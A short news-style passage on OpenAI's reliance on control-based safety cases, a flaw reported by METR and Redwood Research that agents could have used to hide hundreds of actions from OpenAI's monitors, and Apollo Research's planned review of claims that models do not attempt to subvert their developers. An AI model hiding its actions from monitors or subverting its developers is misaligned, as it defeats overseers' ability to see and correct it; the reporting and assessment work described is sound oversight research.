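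OpenAI's safety cases rely mostly on control. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on sandboxes and security during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". That makes the cases less dependent on theories of training, but control arguments have gaps too. In October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the two organisations haven't verified this.

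In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. One assessor, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

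The claims about tests and internal use rest mostly on observation. The claim about training needs more theory, because records can show which actions earned reward but not what the model learned from them. Apollo plans to publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess.
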